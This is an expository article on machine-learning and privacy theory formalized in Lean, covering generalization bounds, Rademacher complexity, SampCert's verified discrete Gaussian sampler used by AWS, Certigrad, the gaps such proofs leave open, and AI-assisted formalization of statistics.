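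AI has probably made the shortage worse, because it makes Lean code much easier to write while maintainers must still make the final decision. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman attributes part of the growth in open pull requests to AI tools, but admits to having found no statistics over time. Rothgang warns that even well-meant AI-written submissions risk burning out reviewers if their submitters do not understand the code. Mathlib forbids AI-written comments, and many reviewers refuse to review work without a human author. They see review partly as a way to teach new contributors, and their time is already full.

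Some of this code may go elsewhere, for instance to Tau Ceti, where AI systems do the reviewing. Morrison and Commelin have also proposed a library called "merely-true" that would have no human review and accept almost anything that compiles. With each new Lean release, it would delete every file that no longer worked, in the hope that AI agents would repair and restore them. thequantummilkman likes the proposal but would rather keep the statements and mark their broken proofs as missing, because deleting files could regularly remove large parts of the library.

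## Generalization bounds proved in Lean, from decision stumps to Rademacher complexity

In 2019, Tassarotti and colleagues used Lean to prove a generalization bound for classifiers with a single adjustable number. At the time, Mathlib had measures and integrals but no probability library. Sonoda and colleagues presented the full version of their work in July 2026, with a theorem that covers almost any class of models with bounded losses. By then, Mathlib had a large theory of probability. Both groups still had to formalize a good deal of mathematics that textbook writers take for granted.

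### Learning a threshold from 59 patients

Suppose people have a disease exactly when the level of some protein in their blood is at or below an unknown threshold t. A scientist has the levels of n patients, drawn independently from an unknown distribution μ, and knows which of them have the disease. The learning algorithm takes the highest level among the sick patients as its estimate t̂, or 0 if none are sick. The resulting classifier, called a decision stump, labels new patients as sick if their level is at most t̂.

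Every sick patient in the sample has a level of at most t, so t̂ is at most t as well. The classifier therefore makes mistakes only on levels in the interval (t̂, t], and its error is the probability μ(t̂, t]. The theorem states that this error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.05 the quotient is 58.4, so 59 patients are enough. The formula in the Lean code subtracts 1 from the quotient because a vector of size n there holds n + 1 patients. A class of classifiers is PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if some algorithm has a sample size of this kind that is enough for every distribution.

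This sample is much smaller than the 738 patients that Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate the error of even one fixed classifier to within 0.05 at the same confidence. A small sample is enough because the proof assumes that some threshold classifies everyone perfectly. If the records list even one healthy patient with a high level as sick, t̂ can end up above t and the argument fails. Tassarotti and colleagues left the version without this assumption for later work.

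### A mistake in the textbook proof

The usual proof takes a few lines. If at most a share ε of the population is sick, the error cannot exceed ε, since the classifier errs only on sick people. Otherwise, choose a point θ below t so that the interval [θ, t] has probability exactly ε. If at least one patient in the sample falls in this interval, so does t̂, and the error is at most ε. The probability that all n patients fall outside the interval is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

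However, θ may not exist. Suppose the level is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. The interval [θ, 0.5] has probability 0.5 if θ is 0 and probability 0 if θ is larger, so it never has probability 0.25. Tassarotti and colleagues found this mistake in two of the three standard textbooks they followed, which treat the two-dimensional version of the problem, learning a rectangle. The third book defines θ correctly but says only that it is "not hard to see" that the definition works.

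The correct θ is the supremum of the points d for which [d, t] has probability at least ε. It satisfies two inequalities:

μ[θ, t] ≥ ε and μ(θ, t] ≤ ε.

The first implies that each patient misses the closed interval with probability at most 1 − ε. The second implies that the error is at most ε whenever t̂ is at least θ. In the example, θ is 0. If the sample contains at least one patient with level 0, then t̂ is 0 and the error is the probability of (0, 0.5], which is 0.

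Proving these two inequalities was the hardest part of the formalization. It requires choosing a sequence of points that approaches θ and showing that the probabilities of the corresponding intervals converge. Tassarotti and colleagues attach little importance to the mistake. The books also prove the result correctly from a more general theory, and the problem in one of them had already appeared in an errata list.

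### What early projects could take from Mathlib

Tassarotti and colleagues modeled the sampling process with the Giry monad, which was already in Mathlib. It provides an operation that draws x from a distribution μ and then draws from a second distribution that depends on x. This let them write training as a short program that draws n levels, labels them and passes them to the learning algorithm. The construction relies on the sigma-algebra on measures that Hölzl had added to Mathlib, and was one of the few early uses of that sigma-algebra.

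Other things were missing, including the basic fact that an increasing function is measurable. The project needed it to show that μ[0, x] is a measurable function of x, and hence that the error of the learned classifier is a random variable.

The type of the learning algorithm also caused a problem. In textbooks the algorithm returns a classifier, which is a function, and this leads to the difficulty with random functions that Hirata's quasi-Borel spaces solve in Isabelle. Tassarotti and colleagues had the algorithm return the number t̂ instead. The list of levels also needed care, because Lean can derive a sigma-algebra on lists either from their topology or from the sigma-algebras of the entries. The two agree for lists of real numbers, and the proof that the algorithm is measurable depends on this agreement.

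Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, give an idea of the total effort required. Because Mathlib had no probability library, they wrote one of about 2,500 lines as a special case of its measure theory. They then tried to make random programs easier to reason about. With the Giry monad, a program with several random steps becomes a nested integral, which Lean cannot evaluate. They instead drew all the random numbers in advance and rewrote the program as an ordinary function of them, much as Hurd had done with coin flips.

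For example, suppose a program draws a rate θ uniformly from [0, 1] and then sets X to 1 with probability θ and to 0 otherwise. The rewritten program takes two uniform random numbers, u₁ and u₂. It returns u₁ as θ and can set X to 1 exactly when u₂ is greater than 1 − u₁. Tristan and colleagues wrote a translator that does this for programs in a small language based on Pyro, a Python tool for probabilistic models. The translator also produces the proofs of measurability by combining proofs the team wrote by hand for each basic operation.

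They tested the method on a model of hiring decisions. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a protected group's selection rate can count as evidence of discrimination if it is below four fifths of the majority's rate. In the model, the majority's rate is θ, and the minority's rate φ is uniformly distributed between 0.8θ and 1. X and Y indicate whether the employer selects one member of each group. The claim is that P(Y = 1) ≥ 0.8·P(X = 1).

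To prove it, let Y′ be the decision for an applicant whose rate is exactly 0.8θ, computed from the same random number as Y. Since φ is at least 0.8θ, any random number that makes Y′ equal to 1 also makes Y equal to 1. The proof therefore only has to show that one set of random numbers contains another, which involves no integrals. The result is about a model that statisticians could use as the "fair" hypothesis in a test. It doesn't establish that any actual employer is fair. Tristan and colleagues expect the translation to be awkward for programs with complicated loops, and suggest using it only for parts of them. The decision-stump proof, their other example, didn't need the translator because its learning algorithm makes no random choices.

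### Rademacher complexity

The decision-stump proof relies on the geometry of thresholds and would be no help with another class of models. Sonoda and colleagues formalized a method that works for many classes at once. Let F be a class of functions with values between −b and b. In applications, each f in F usually belongs to one model, and f(x) is that model's loss on the example x. For a sample x₁, …, xₙ, the quantity to control is the largest deviation over the class,

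D = sup over f in F of | (1/n)·Σ f(xₖ) − E[f(x)] |.

Like the finite-class bound, a bound on D holds for whichever model an algorithm picks.

The Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in F can fit random noise. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be signs, each +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on the sample is

R̂ = the average, over all 2ⁿ choices of signs, of sup over f in F of | (1/n)·Σ σₖ f(xₖ) |.

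The Rademacher complexity R is the expectation of R̂ over samples. The earlier class contains every assignment of "even" and "odd", now written as +1 and −1, to student ID numbers. For any choice of signs, some member of this class matches all of them on n different students, so R̂ is 1, the largest possible value. If the class contains only the constant function 1, R̂ is the average absolute value of (1/n)·Σ σₖ, which is about 0.8/√n.

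The main theorem states that, for every ε ≥ 0,

P( D ≥ 2R + ε ) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2b²)).

Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D ≤ 2R + b·√( 2·ln(1/δ)/n ).

Textbooks often assume that losses lie between 0 and b, which halves the last term to b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The Lean theorem allows negative values, so it has the larger constant.

### Symmetrization and McDiarmid's inequality

The proof first shows that the expectation of D is at most 2R. The difficulty is that D contains the expectations E[f(x)], which depend on the unknown distribution. Symmetrization removes them by imagining a second independent sample x′₁, …, x′ₙ, whose average has expectation E[f(x)]. Since the supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum,

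E[D] ≤ E[ sup | (1/n)·Σ (f(xₖ) − f(x′ₖ)) | ].

Exchanging xₖ and x′ₖ reverses the sign of the k-th term. The two examples have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, so the exchange leaves the expectation unchanged. One can therefore insert any signs σₖ in front of the terms, and also average over all choices of signs. By the triangle inequality, the result is at most the sum of two expectations, one for each sample, and both equal R.

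It remains to show that D is rarely much larger than its expectation. This follows from McDiarmid's inequality, as in the spam example. Replacing one example changes D by at most 2b/n, so cⱼ = 2b/n for every j and the sum of the squares is 4b²/n. The probability that D exceeds its expectation by at least ε is therefore at most exp(−nε²/(2b²)).

Isabelle already had a proof of McDiarmid's inequality, but Sonoda and colleagues had to prove it in Lean. The usual proof, given in Hsu's *McDiarmid's Inequality* (2024), tracks the expected value of the function as the examples are revealed one at a time. Let Vₖ be this expected value given the first k examples, so that V₀ is the overall expectation and Vₙ is the actual value. Given the earlier examples, the step Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁ has expectation zero and lies in an interval of length at most cₖ, so by Hoeffding's lemma the expectation of exp(λ(Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁))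 is at most exp(λ²cₖ²/8). Multiplying these bounds and applying Markov's inequality completes the proof, much as for Hoeffding's inequality.

Mathlib had the conditional expectations this proof needs, but Sonoda and colleagues found them hard to compute with, because a conditional expectation is defined only by the integrals it must have. They instead defined Vₖ as an ordinary integral over the remaining examples, with the first k held fixed, which is equivalent because the examples are independent. With conditional expectations, V₀, V₁, … is automatically a martingale, but with this definition they had to prove it separately. At the time, Mathlib also lacked the Doob–Dynkin lemma, which it now includes and by which any quantity that depends only on the first k examples is a measurable function of them.

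### Suprema over uncountable classes

The argument so far treats D as a random variable, which requires it to be measurable. This is easy to prove for a countable class, and Mathlib has a lemma for it. The supremum of countably many functions exceeds a number a exactly when at least one of them does, so the event is a countable union of measurable sets. But linear models with real weights form an uncountable class, and a sigma-algebra need not contain uncountable unions.

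D is not always measurable. For example, let A be a non-measurable set of numbers between 0 and 1. For each a in A, let fₐ be the function that equals 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. Each of these functions is measurable and has expectation 0 under the uniform distribution. For a sample with a single number x, D is 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. The event that D is at least 1/2 is therefore A, which has no defined probability.

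The theorem could still be stated in Lean for this class. Mathlib extends each measure to all sets by giving a set the smallest measure of any measurable set that covers it, and it sets the integral of a non-measurable function to 0. The class would then have Rademacher complexity 0, and the bound would be false for a suitable choice of A. So the theorem needs a hypothesis that excludes such classes.

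Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes, then extended it to classes whose parameters form a separable space. A space is separable if it has a countable dense subset, one with points arbitrarily close to every point of the space. For example, vectors with rational entries are a countable dense subset of the vectors with real entries. If f(x) depends continuously on the parameters for every x, its supremum over all parameters equals its supremum over the dense subset. The same holds for the sums with random signs, so restricting the parameters to that subset doesn't change R̂ or R.

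D also contains the expectations E[f(x)], so the proof must show that these depend continuously on the parameters too. Suppose a sequence of parameters converges. Then the corresponding values f(x) converge for every x, and since they all lie between −b and b, their expectations converge by the dominated convergence theorem. In some unusual spaces, sequences are not enough to establish continuity, so the theorem also assumes that the parameter space is first countable, as all metric spaces are. Since all three quantities are unchanged, the theorem for countable classes gives the result.

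Learning theorists use the conclusion routinely, but Sonoda and colleagues could not find these conditions stated together in a standard textbook. The conditions are mild for neural networks. If the activation functions are continuous and the loss is continuous and bounded, the loss on each example varies continuously with the weights.

Decision stumps do not meet the continuity condition under the usual topology, because the label of a patient with level x jumps when the threshold passes x. However, the Lean theorem allows any topology on the parameters, so a user could choose the one in which thresholds can approach a threshold t only from above. Each patient's label is then a continuous function of the threshold, and the rational thresholds remain dense, so the theorem applies. The user would still have to bound the complexity of the class, for instance with the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

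### Linear predictors

The theorem is only useful together with a bound on R. Sonoda and colleagues worked this out for linear predictors, which map an input vector x to the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with a weight vector w. If the weight vectors have length at most W and the inputs have length at most X, then

R̂ ≤ XW/√n.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the supremum over w by W times the length of the vector (1/n)·Σ σₖxₖ. Its squared length is the sum of the terms σⱼσₖ⟨xⱼ, xₖ⟩/n². When j and k differ, the term averages to zero, because flipping σⱼ pairs each choice of signs with one that cancels it. The remaining terms add up to at most X²/n, and the average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound.

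A second bound applies when the absolute values of the weights add up to at most W and each input has d entries, all between −X and X. R̂ is then at most XW·√(2·ln(2d)/n). With a million features, 10,000 examples and X = W = 1, this is about 0.054, so the bound can be small even with a very large number of features if the absolute values of the weights have a small sum.

With X = W = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity in the first bound is at most 0.01. Since the predictions lie between −1 and 1, b is 1, and the last term of the theorem is 0.0245. With probability at least 95%, every such model's average prediction on the sample is therefore within 0.045 of its expected prediction. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, the project's page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists bounds of this kind as proved from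 start to finish.

People usually care about the loss rather than the prediction. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that changing a prediction by s changes the loss by at most s. By a result called the contraction inequality, applying such a loss does not increase the Rademacher complexity, provided one leaves out the absolute values in its definition. The textbook bound for losses between 0 and 1 then shows that, with probability at least 95%, no model's true loss exceeds its training loss by more than

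2·0.01 + √( ln 20 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.032.

This last calculation is not fully formalized. In their 2026 paper, Sonoda and colleagues listed the contraction inequality as future work. According to Reservoir, the project has since proved it for finite classes and plans to extend it. The theorem does not yet cover the set of all weight vectors of length at most 1, which is infinite. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because weight vectors stored as 32-bit numbers form a finite class and this bound, unlike the finite-class bound for spam filters, does not grow with the number of models. But the Lean theorem would give a larger figure than 0.032, because of its constant and because its complexity includes the absolute values. The project also plans to improve the constants.

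The repository also includes results that make the theorem easier to use. One version replaces R, which depends on the unknown distribution, with the complexity R̂ of the observed sample. Another compares the model with the lowest training loss to the best model in the class. If every model's training loss is within D of its true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2D above the best model's, because the training loss of each of the two models can be off by up to D.

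### Dudley's entropy integral

Few classes allow a calculation as short as the one for linear predictors. Dudley's entropy integral bounds the complexity of a class by the number of functions needed to approximate it. Define the distance between two functions as the root mean square of their difference on the sample. The covering number N(u) is the smallest number of functions in the class such that every other function in it is within distance u of one of them. Suppose that every function in the class is within distance c of zero. Then for every ε between 0 and c/2,

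R̂ ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with the integral from ε to c/2.

Here R̂ is again the version without absolute values. The name comes from the logarithm of the covering number, which mathematicians call entropy.

The proof starts from Massart's lemma, which states that a class of N functions within distance r of zero has complexity at most r·√(2·ln N/n). The simplest way to use it is to replace each function by its nearest neighbour among N(u) functions. This gives

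R̂ ≤ u + c·√(2·ln N(u)/n).

A small u makes the first term small but the second large. Chaining gives a better bound by approximating each function at distances c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on. The function is then the sum of a coarse approximation, a series of corrections and a small remainder. The finer levels have many possible corrections, but each is small, so the large logarithms in Massart's lemma are multiplied by small factors r. The integral bounds the sum over all levels.

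The gain from chaining depends on the class. For functions on [0, 1] with values between 0 and 1 and slopes between −1 and 1, ln N(u) grows like 1/u. A single approximation then gives a bound that shrinks like 1/∛n, while chaining gives 1/√n. For small classes, the factor of 12 in Dudley's bound can make it looser than the bound from a single approximation. One example is a family with one parameter between 0 and 1, where moving the parameter by s changes each value by at most s. With c = 1 and n = 10,000, Dudley's bound is about 0.07, but a single approximation at distance 0.005 gives 0.035.

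Textbooks often ignore the difference between the two versions of R̂, for example by considering only classes that contain −f whenever they contain f. The difference can matter. For the class containing only the constant function 1, the version without absolute values is 0, while the version with them is positive. Sonoda and colleagues kept both definitions and proved lemmas that compare them. Reservoir now also lists a form of Dudley's bound with absolute values and a generalization bound derived from it. Users still have to supply the covering numbers, except for finite classes and one-parameter families like the one above. The project's plans include estimates for neural networks with bounded weights.

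### What came from Mathlib and what went back

Mathlib supplied the integrals, the convergence theorems, the topology and the product measures that represent the sample. Sonoda and colleagues had to formalize many results that it lacked. Besides the independence of the sample, these were Hoeffding's lemma, McDiarmid's inequality, Massart's lemma, the symmetrization argument, the reduction to a countable dense subset, and the theory of covering numbers with its chaining construction. The work took more than two years and was mostly manual, although from mid-2025 AI models helped with routine tasks such as converting between types of numbers.

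Only a small part of this work is known to have moved into Mathlib. In October 2024 Tsukamoto, a member of the team, submitted Popoviciu's inequality, which bounds the variance of a random variable between a and b by (b − a)²/4. This was preparation for Hoeffding's lemma, which Tsukamoto submitted five days later. The second derivative of ln E[exp(tX)] is the variance of X under a modified distribution on the same interval, so Popoviciu's inequality bounds it, and integrating twice gives the lemma.

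In his review of the lemma, Degenne recalled that when he proposed Hoeffding's inequality for the Lean 3 version of Mathlib, Gouëzel pointed out that the same proof would also give the more general Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which applies to martingales. Degenne added that inequality to Mathlib in 2025, independently of Sonoda's team. It would probably allow a shorter proof of McDiarmid's inequality, because it covers the steps Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁. In July 2026, however, Sonoda and colleagues still listed their own repository as the place to find McDiarmid's inequality in Lean.

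Other people have meanwhile formalized the same results again. Reservoir also lists a library of statistics and machine learning with its own proofs of McDiarmid's inequality, symmetrization and Massart's lemma. Reservoir's *FormalSLT* describes another, with symmetrization, contraction and generalization bounds. Combining these libraries would require reconciling differences in definitions and Lean versions. For example, Reservoir's *FoML* (2026) lists a September release of the Sonoda team's code that builds with Lean 4.32.0, while FormalSLT uses 4.32.2.

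## SampCert: from a library theorem to running code

SampCert is a Lean project whose proofs build on Mathlib. Unlike the generalization bounds, its theorems are about algorithms that a company runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses them to generate the random noise it adds to statistics to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset. SampCert's main developer, Jean-Baptiste Tristan, had earlier worked on the decision-stump proof.

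### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. If the number is 130 with Alice's record and 129 without it, anyone who learns both numbers knows that Alice has the disease. Under differential privacy, the hospital instead publishes a random answer whose distribution hardly depends on any one person's record.

Two datasets are adjacent if they differ by one person's record. A mechanism M takes a dataset and returns a random output. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every measurable set S of outputs,

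P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε)·P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding Alice's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. The hospital can achieve this by adding to the count a random integer from the discrete Laplace distribution, which gives each integer x a probability proportional to exp(−ε|x|). A published answer of 135 requires noise of 5 if the true count is 130 and noise of 6 if it is 129. For any published answer, the two noise values differ by 1, so their probabilities differ by a factor of at most exp(ε).

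Private training of a model works in a similar way. At each step of stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm limits how far one example can move the gradient and then adds Gaussian noise. The simplest rule for combining steps adds up their values of ε and δ, which gives poor guarantees after thousands of steps. Researchers get better ones from the Rényi divergence. For distributions with densities p and q and a number α > 1, it is

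ln( E[(p(Y)/q(Y))^α] ) / (α − 1), where Y has density q.

The Rényi divergence of order α between two normal distributions with variance σ² and means a distance r apart is αr²/(2σ²). Bounds on the divergence add over successive steps. A mechanism with divergence at most ρ is (ε, δ)-differentially private for ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), for any δ between 0 and 1.

If training takes 1,000 steps, σ is 100, and one example moves the gradient by at most 1, the total divergence is at most 0.05α. Choosing α = 16 then gives ε ≈ 1.6 for δ = 10⁻⁵. Converting each step separately and adding the results gives ε ≈ 61 for the same δ. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, 2026) proves these rules in Isabelle, along with a rough privacy bound for stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian noise.

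### Why the noise has to be exact

This all assumes that the noise has exactly the stated distribution, which ordinary floating-point code does not achieve. As an exaggerated example, suppose a program only adds noise in multiples of 0.3. If the hospital publishes 129.6, the true count could be 129, with noise of 0.6, but not 130, which would require noise of −0.4. This one answer reveals that Alice is healthy, even though a histogram of the noise might look fine.

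The gaps in real floating-point noise are much smaller, but attackers can still use them. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, cites an attack by Ilya Mironov that broke differential privacy this way. An approximately correct sampler can still give a guarantee with a larger δ, but then someone has to prove how large its error is. SampCert avoids the problem by using whole-number arithmetic to compute integers from random bits.

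### How the sampler works

SampCert's discrete Gaussian distribution gives each integer x a probability proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)). A computer cannot store most values of the exponential function exactly, but it can produce an event that has exactly such a probability. Let γ be a fraction between 0 and 1. Flip coins that succeed with probability γ, γ/2, γ/3 and so on, until one fails. The first k flips all succeed with probability γᵏ/k!, so the first failure comes at an odd-numbered flip with probability

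1 − γ + γ²/2 − γ³/6 + ··· = exp(−γ).

The program can simulate a coin that succeeds with probability a/b by drawing just one random whole number below b. It can use such coins to make decisions with probability exp(−γ) without computing exp(−γ).

To sample from the discrete Gaussian, the program first draws an integer y from a discrete Laplace distribution, with probability proportional to exp(−|y|/t), where t is a whole number close to σ. It keeps y with probability exp(−(|y| − σ²/t)²/(2σ²)) and otherwise starts again. The product of the two expressions is a constant times exp(−y²/(2σ²)), so the values it keeps follow the discrete Gaussian.

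SampCert represents a random program as a function that gives the probability of each possible result. The correctness theorem for the sampler is that it returns each integer x with probability exp(−x²/(2σ²)) divided by the sum of that expression over all integers. The sampler has no fixed number of rounds, so the probability of each result is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the sampler returns it within n rounds. These limits add up to 1, so the program stops with probability 1. Because there are only countably many possible results, SampCert can use sums instead of integrals and avoids most of the measurability and integrability proofs that slowed other projects.

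### A theorem from outside probability

The privacy proof for the discrete Gaussian needs a result that few people would expect in a probability library. Suppose the true answers for two adjacent datasets are the integers a and b. Computing the Rényi divergence between the noisy answers leads to the sum

G(m) = Σ exp(−(x − m)²/(2σ²)) over all integers x, with m = αa + (1 − α)b.

For ordinary Gaussian noise, an integral takes the place of this sum and does not depend on m. The sum does depend on m slightly, and m need not be an integer because α can be any number above 1. The Poisson summation formula, a theorem of Fourier analysis, rewrites the sum as

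G(m) = σ√(2π) · Σ exp(−2π²σ²k²)·cos(2πkm) over all integers k.

Each cosine is at most 1, and all of them equal 1 when m is 0, so G(m) is at most G(0). The divergence is therefore at most α(a − b)²/(2σ²), the same as for ordinary Gaussian noise. This bound holds for every α, a property called zero-concentrated differential privacy.

SampCert relies heavily on Mathlib, for example for the Poisson summation formula, according to the project's package page (Tristan, 2024). The proofs also need power series and infinite sums, which Mathlib has too. A library restricted to probability would probably not have contained the formula, so SampCert is good evidence for keeping probability and analysis in one library. Even with Mathlib, SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof.

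### From Lean to a commercial service

According to Lean FRO, SampCert uses its own extractor to translate the Lean algorithms into the code that runs. The deployed sampler, which bypasses Lean's compiler, draws discrete Gaussian noise more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, an existing privacy library.

The code runs in AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy, which became generally available in April 2024 (AWS, 2024). Companies use Clean Rooms to analyze their combined data without showing each other the underlying records, for instance to study an advertising campaign. The service adds noise to each query result and tracks how many more queries a customer can run.

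Besides sampling, the service therefore has to interpret queries, calibrate the noise and keep the privacy accounts. In its documentation, AWS applies the words "proven correct" only to the sampler. Two AWS executives made a broader claim in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, describing SampCert as a mathematical guarantee that the service's privacy protections are sound. Those protections require a correct sampler, but the sampler's theorem would still be true if the service added too little noise.

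Private training has a different gap. Sato's bound for stochastic gradient descent assumes real-valued noise, which no computer can sample exactly. SampCert provides noise that a computer can sample, but its package page describes private queries rather than training. Rounding gradients to a grid and adding discrete Gaussian noise might connect the two, but someone would have to prove the bound again for that algorithm.

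### Certigrad

An earlier Lean project, from the year Mathlib began, also produced a runnable program. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a system for training models that make random choices as they compute. The loss of such a model is an expectation over those choices. Certigrad computes a random estimate of the gradient of this loss, and the main theorem is that this estimate is unbiased, meaning its expectation is the true gradient.

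For example, suppose a model draws x from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the loss is x². The expected loss is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. We can write x as θ + z, where z has mean 0 and does not depend on θ. The derivative of (θ + z)² with respect to θ is 2(θ + z), which has expectation 2θ, so it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

Writing the proof exposed two mistakes in the code that caches intermediate results. It also showed that the theorem had left out the conditions that every step of the computation has its own identifier, that the integrals exist, and that derivatives can be taken inside them.

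Selsam and colleagues had to write their own mathematical library and took the standard facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals as axioms. At first they left integrability conditions out of these axioms to save work, then added them so that they could trust the proofs. They illustrate the danger of a false axiom with x/x = 1, which implies 0 = 1 unless it excludes x = 0. A similar project today could take many of these facts from Mathlib as theorems.

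The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers and relies on Eigen, a C++ library that the team did not verify, for matrix operations. When Selsam and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits, the loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer than in TensorFlow. The theorem doesn't imply that training converges or that the trained model performs well.

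### What the proofs leave open

The main objection to verified learning is that its theorems hold for idealized arithmetic and for data drawn as they assume, while deployed systems use approximate numbers and receive data that change. Supporters can reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit. For example, Certigrad identified several conditions only because the proof failed without them.

The reply covers only the assumptions inside the theorem. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026), a paper on differential privacy, comes with Lean proofs of its main theorems, and Lean lists only the three standard axioms for them. Such a list would not include SampCert's extractor or the source of its random bits. Exporting a model can also introduce errors. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for neural networks in Lean, warns that a robustness proof for the wrong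 version of a network "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

Proof can deal with approximate arithmetic better than with the other parts of the objection. SampCert uses exact whole numbers, which would be slow for large neural networks. Developers can instead prove limits on the rounding error, which Selsam and colleagues consider possible in principle. MLCert, the Rocq system with guarantees for small networks, used fixed-precision numbers from the start, and the Lean Machine Learning project plans executable algorithms.

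Developers could also verify the translation from a proof assistant to running code, but they mostly test it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes letting an AI agent attack a compression program whose core had been proved correct in Lean. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. It also found a way to crash the program through an unverified file reader.

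Testing random programs is harder. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single probability to within one in a million, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.8 trillion draws. Feeding the same random bits to the Lean algorithm and the extracted code would be more practical, since their outputs should then be identical. AWS uses a similar method for Cedar, its language for access rules. It compares the production code with a verified Lean model on millions of random inputs, as Lean FRO's *Lean Powers Secure Software at AWS* describes.

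Users also have to trust the kernel that checks proofs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within six days that a malicious program could use to get a false theorem accepted. A researcher found one of them with an AI model's help, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Running a second, independent checker reduces the risk but does not remove it. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the checker nanoda did not have the second bug, but that an attacker could have exploited a different bug in nanoda at the same time. An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger either kernel bug.

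SampCert's theorem also assumes that the random bits are uniform and independent. Most computers produce these bits by expanding a short random seed, and nobody has proved that the output is as good as true randomness. Statistical tests catch only crude faults, so users still have to trust the generator.

### Changing data

The objection about changing data mostly doesn't apply to SampCert, because differential privacy has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets, wherever the data came from. The theorem does assume that each person has one record. If Alice is in the hospital's data twice, removing her can change the count by 2, and the guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε. Software can merge records that share an identifier, but it may not recognize that two accounts belong to the same person.

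Certigrad's theorem also holds for any training data. Selsam and colleagues treat noisy data and badly chosen models as causes of failure separate from coding mistakes, although developers tend to blame them when the code is wrong. Ruling out coding mistakes makes the other causes easier to find.

The objection applies fully to a generalization bound, because the bound is about new data from the same distribution. Users can test this assumption for data that have already arrived, but no test or proof can establish it for future data. For example, an email provider can label several hundred randomly chosen emails from this month and estimate its filter's current error rate. If that rate is far above the bound, the emails have probably changed.

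Customers of AWS's service choose ε themselves, and it can be any whole number from 1 to 20, according to AWS's reference page for programmers, *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersOutput*. At ε = 20, one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 485 million, so the setting guarantees very little privacy. Customers also set the amount of noise per query. According to AWS, more noise allows more queries but makes each answer less accurate.

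People whose data are in the system cannot directly check any of this, because a published count of 135 looks the same whether the noise came from a verified sampler, a faulty one or an employee who made it up. Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms* that the public currently has to trust institutions to adopt such algorithms voluntarily.

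## Statistical theory formalized with AI in separate repositories

In 2026, several small teams used AI to write most of the proofs in new Lean libraries of statistical theory. The libraries build on Mathlib but have their own repositories, and the largest has more than 80,000 lines. Lean checked the proofs, but some of the theorems do not mean what their titles suggest.

### How people and AI divided the work

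In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalized the theory behind sharp error rates for regression. They spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. They studied what Mathlib contained, planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas of at most about 300 lines. The AI proved roughly 15% of the results alone, 30% from a sketch and 40% only when given a complete written proof. The remaining 15% required a person to intervene.

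Repeating failed instructions almost never helped, so the team had to work out what the instructions had left vague. In one version, they told the AI to use "a Fatou-type argument" for a limit of integrals of t·ln t. Mathlib's version of Fatou's lemma requires functions that are never negative, and t·ln t is negative for t between 0 and 1. The AI succeeded only with the fourth version, in which the team told it to shift the function upward first.

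In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) left more of the planning to AI. A manager agent assigns tasks to seven kinds of specialist agent, which plan proofs, search Mathlib, write Lean code, and review, merge and audit the results. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The project follows van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*, which covers how estimators behave as the sample grows. Four of the project's five main theorems are about models with finitely many parameters, and the fifth allows infinitely many. The system asks its user before it changes the whole strategy of a proof or keeps an assumption that the book does not support.

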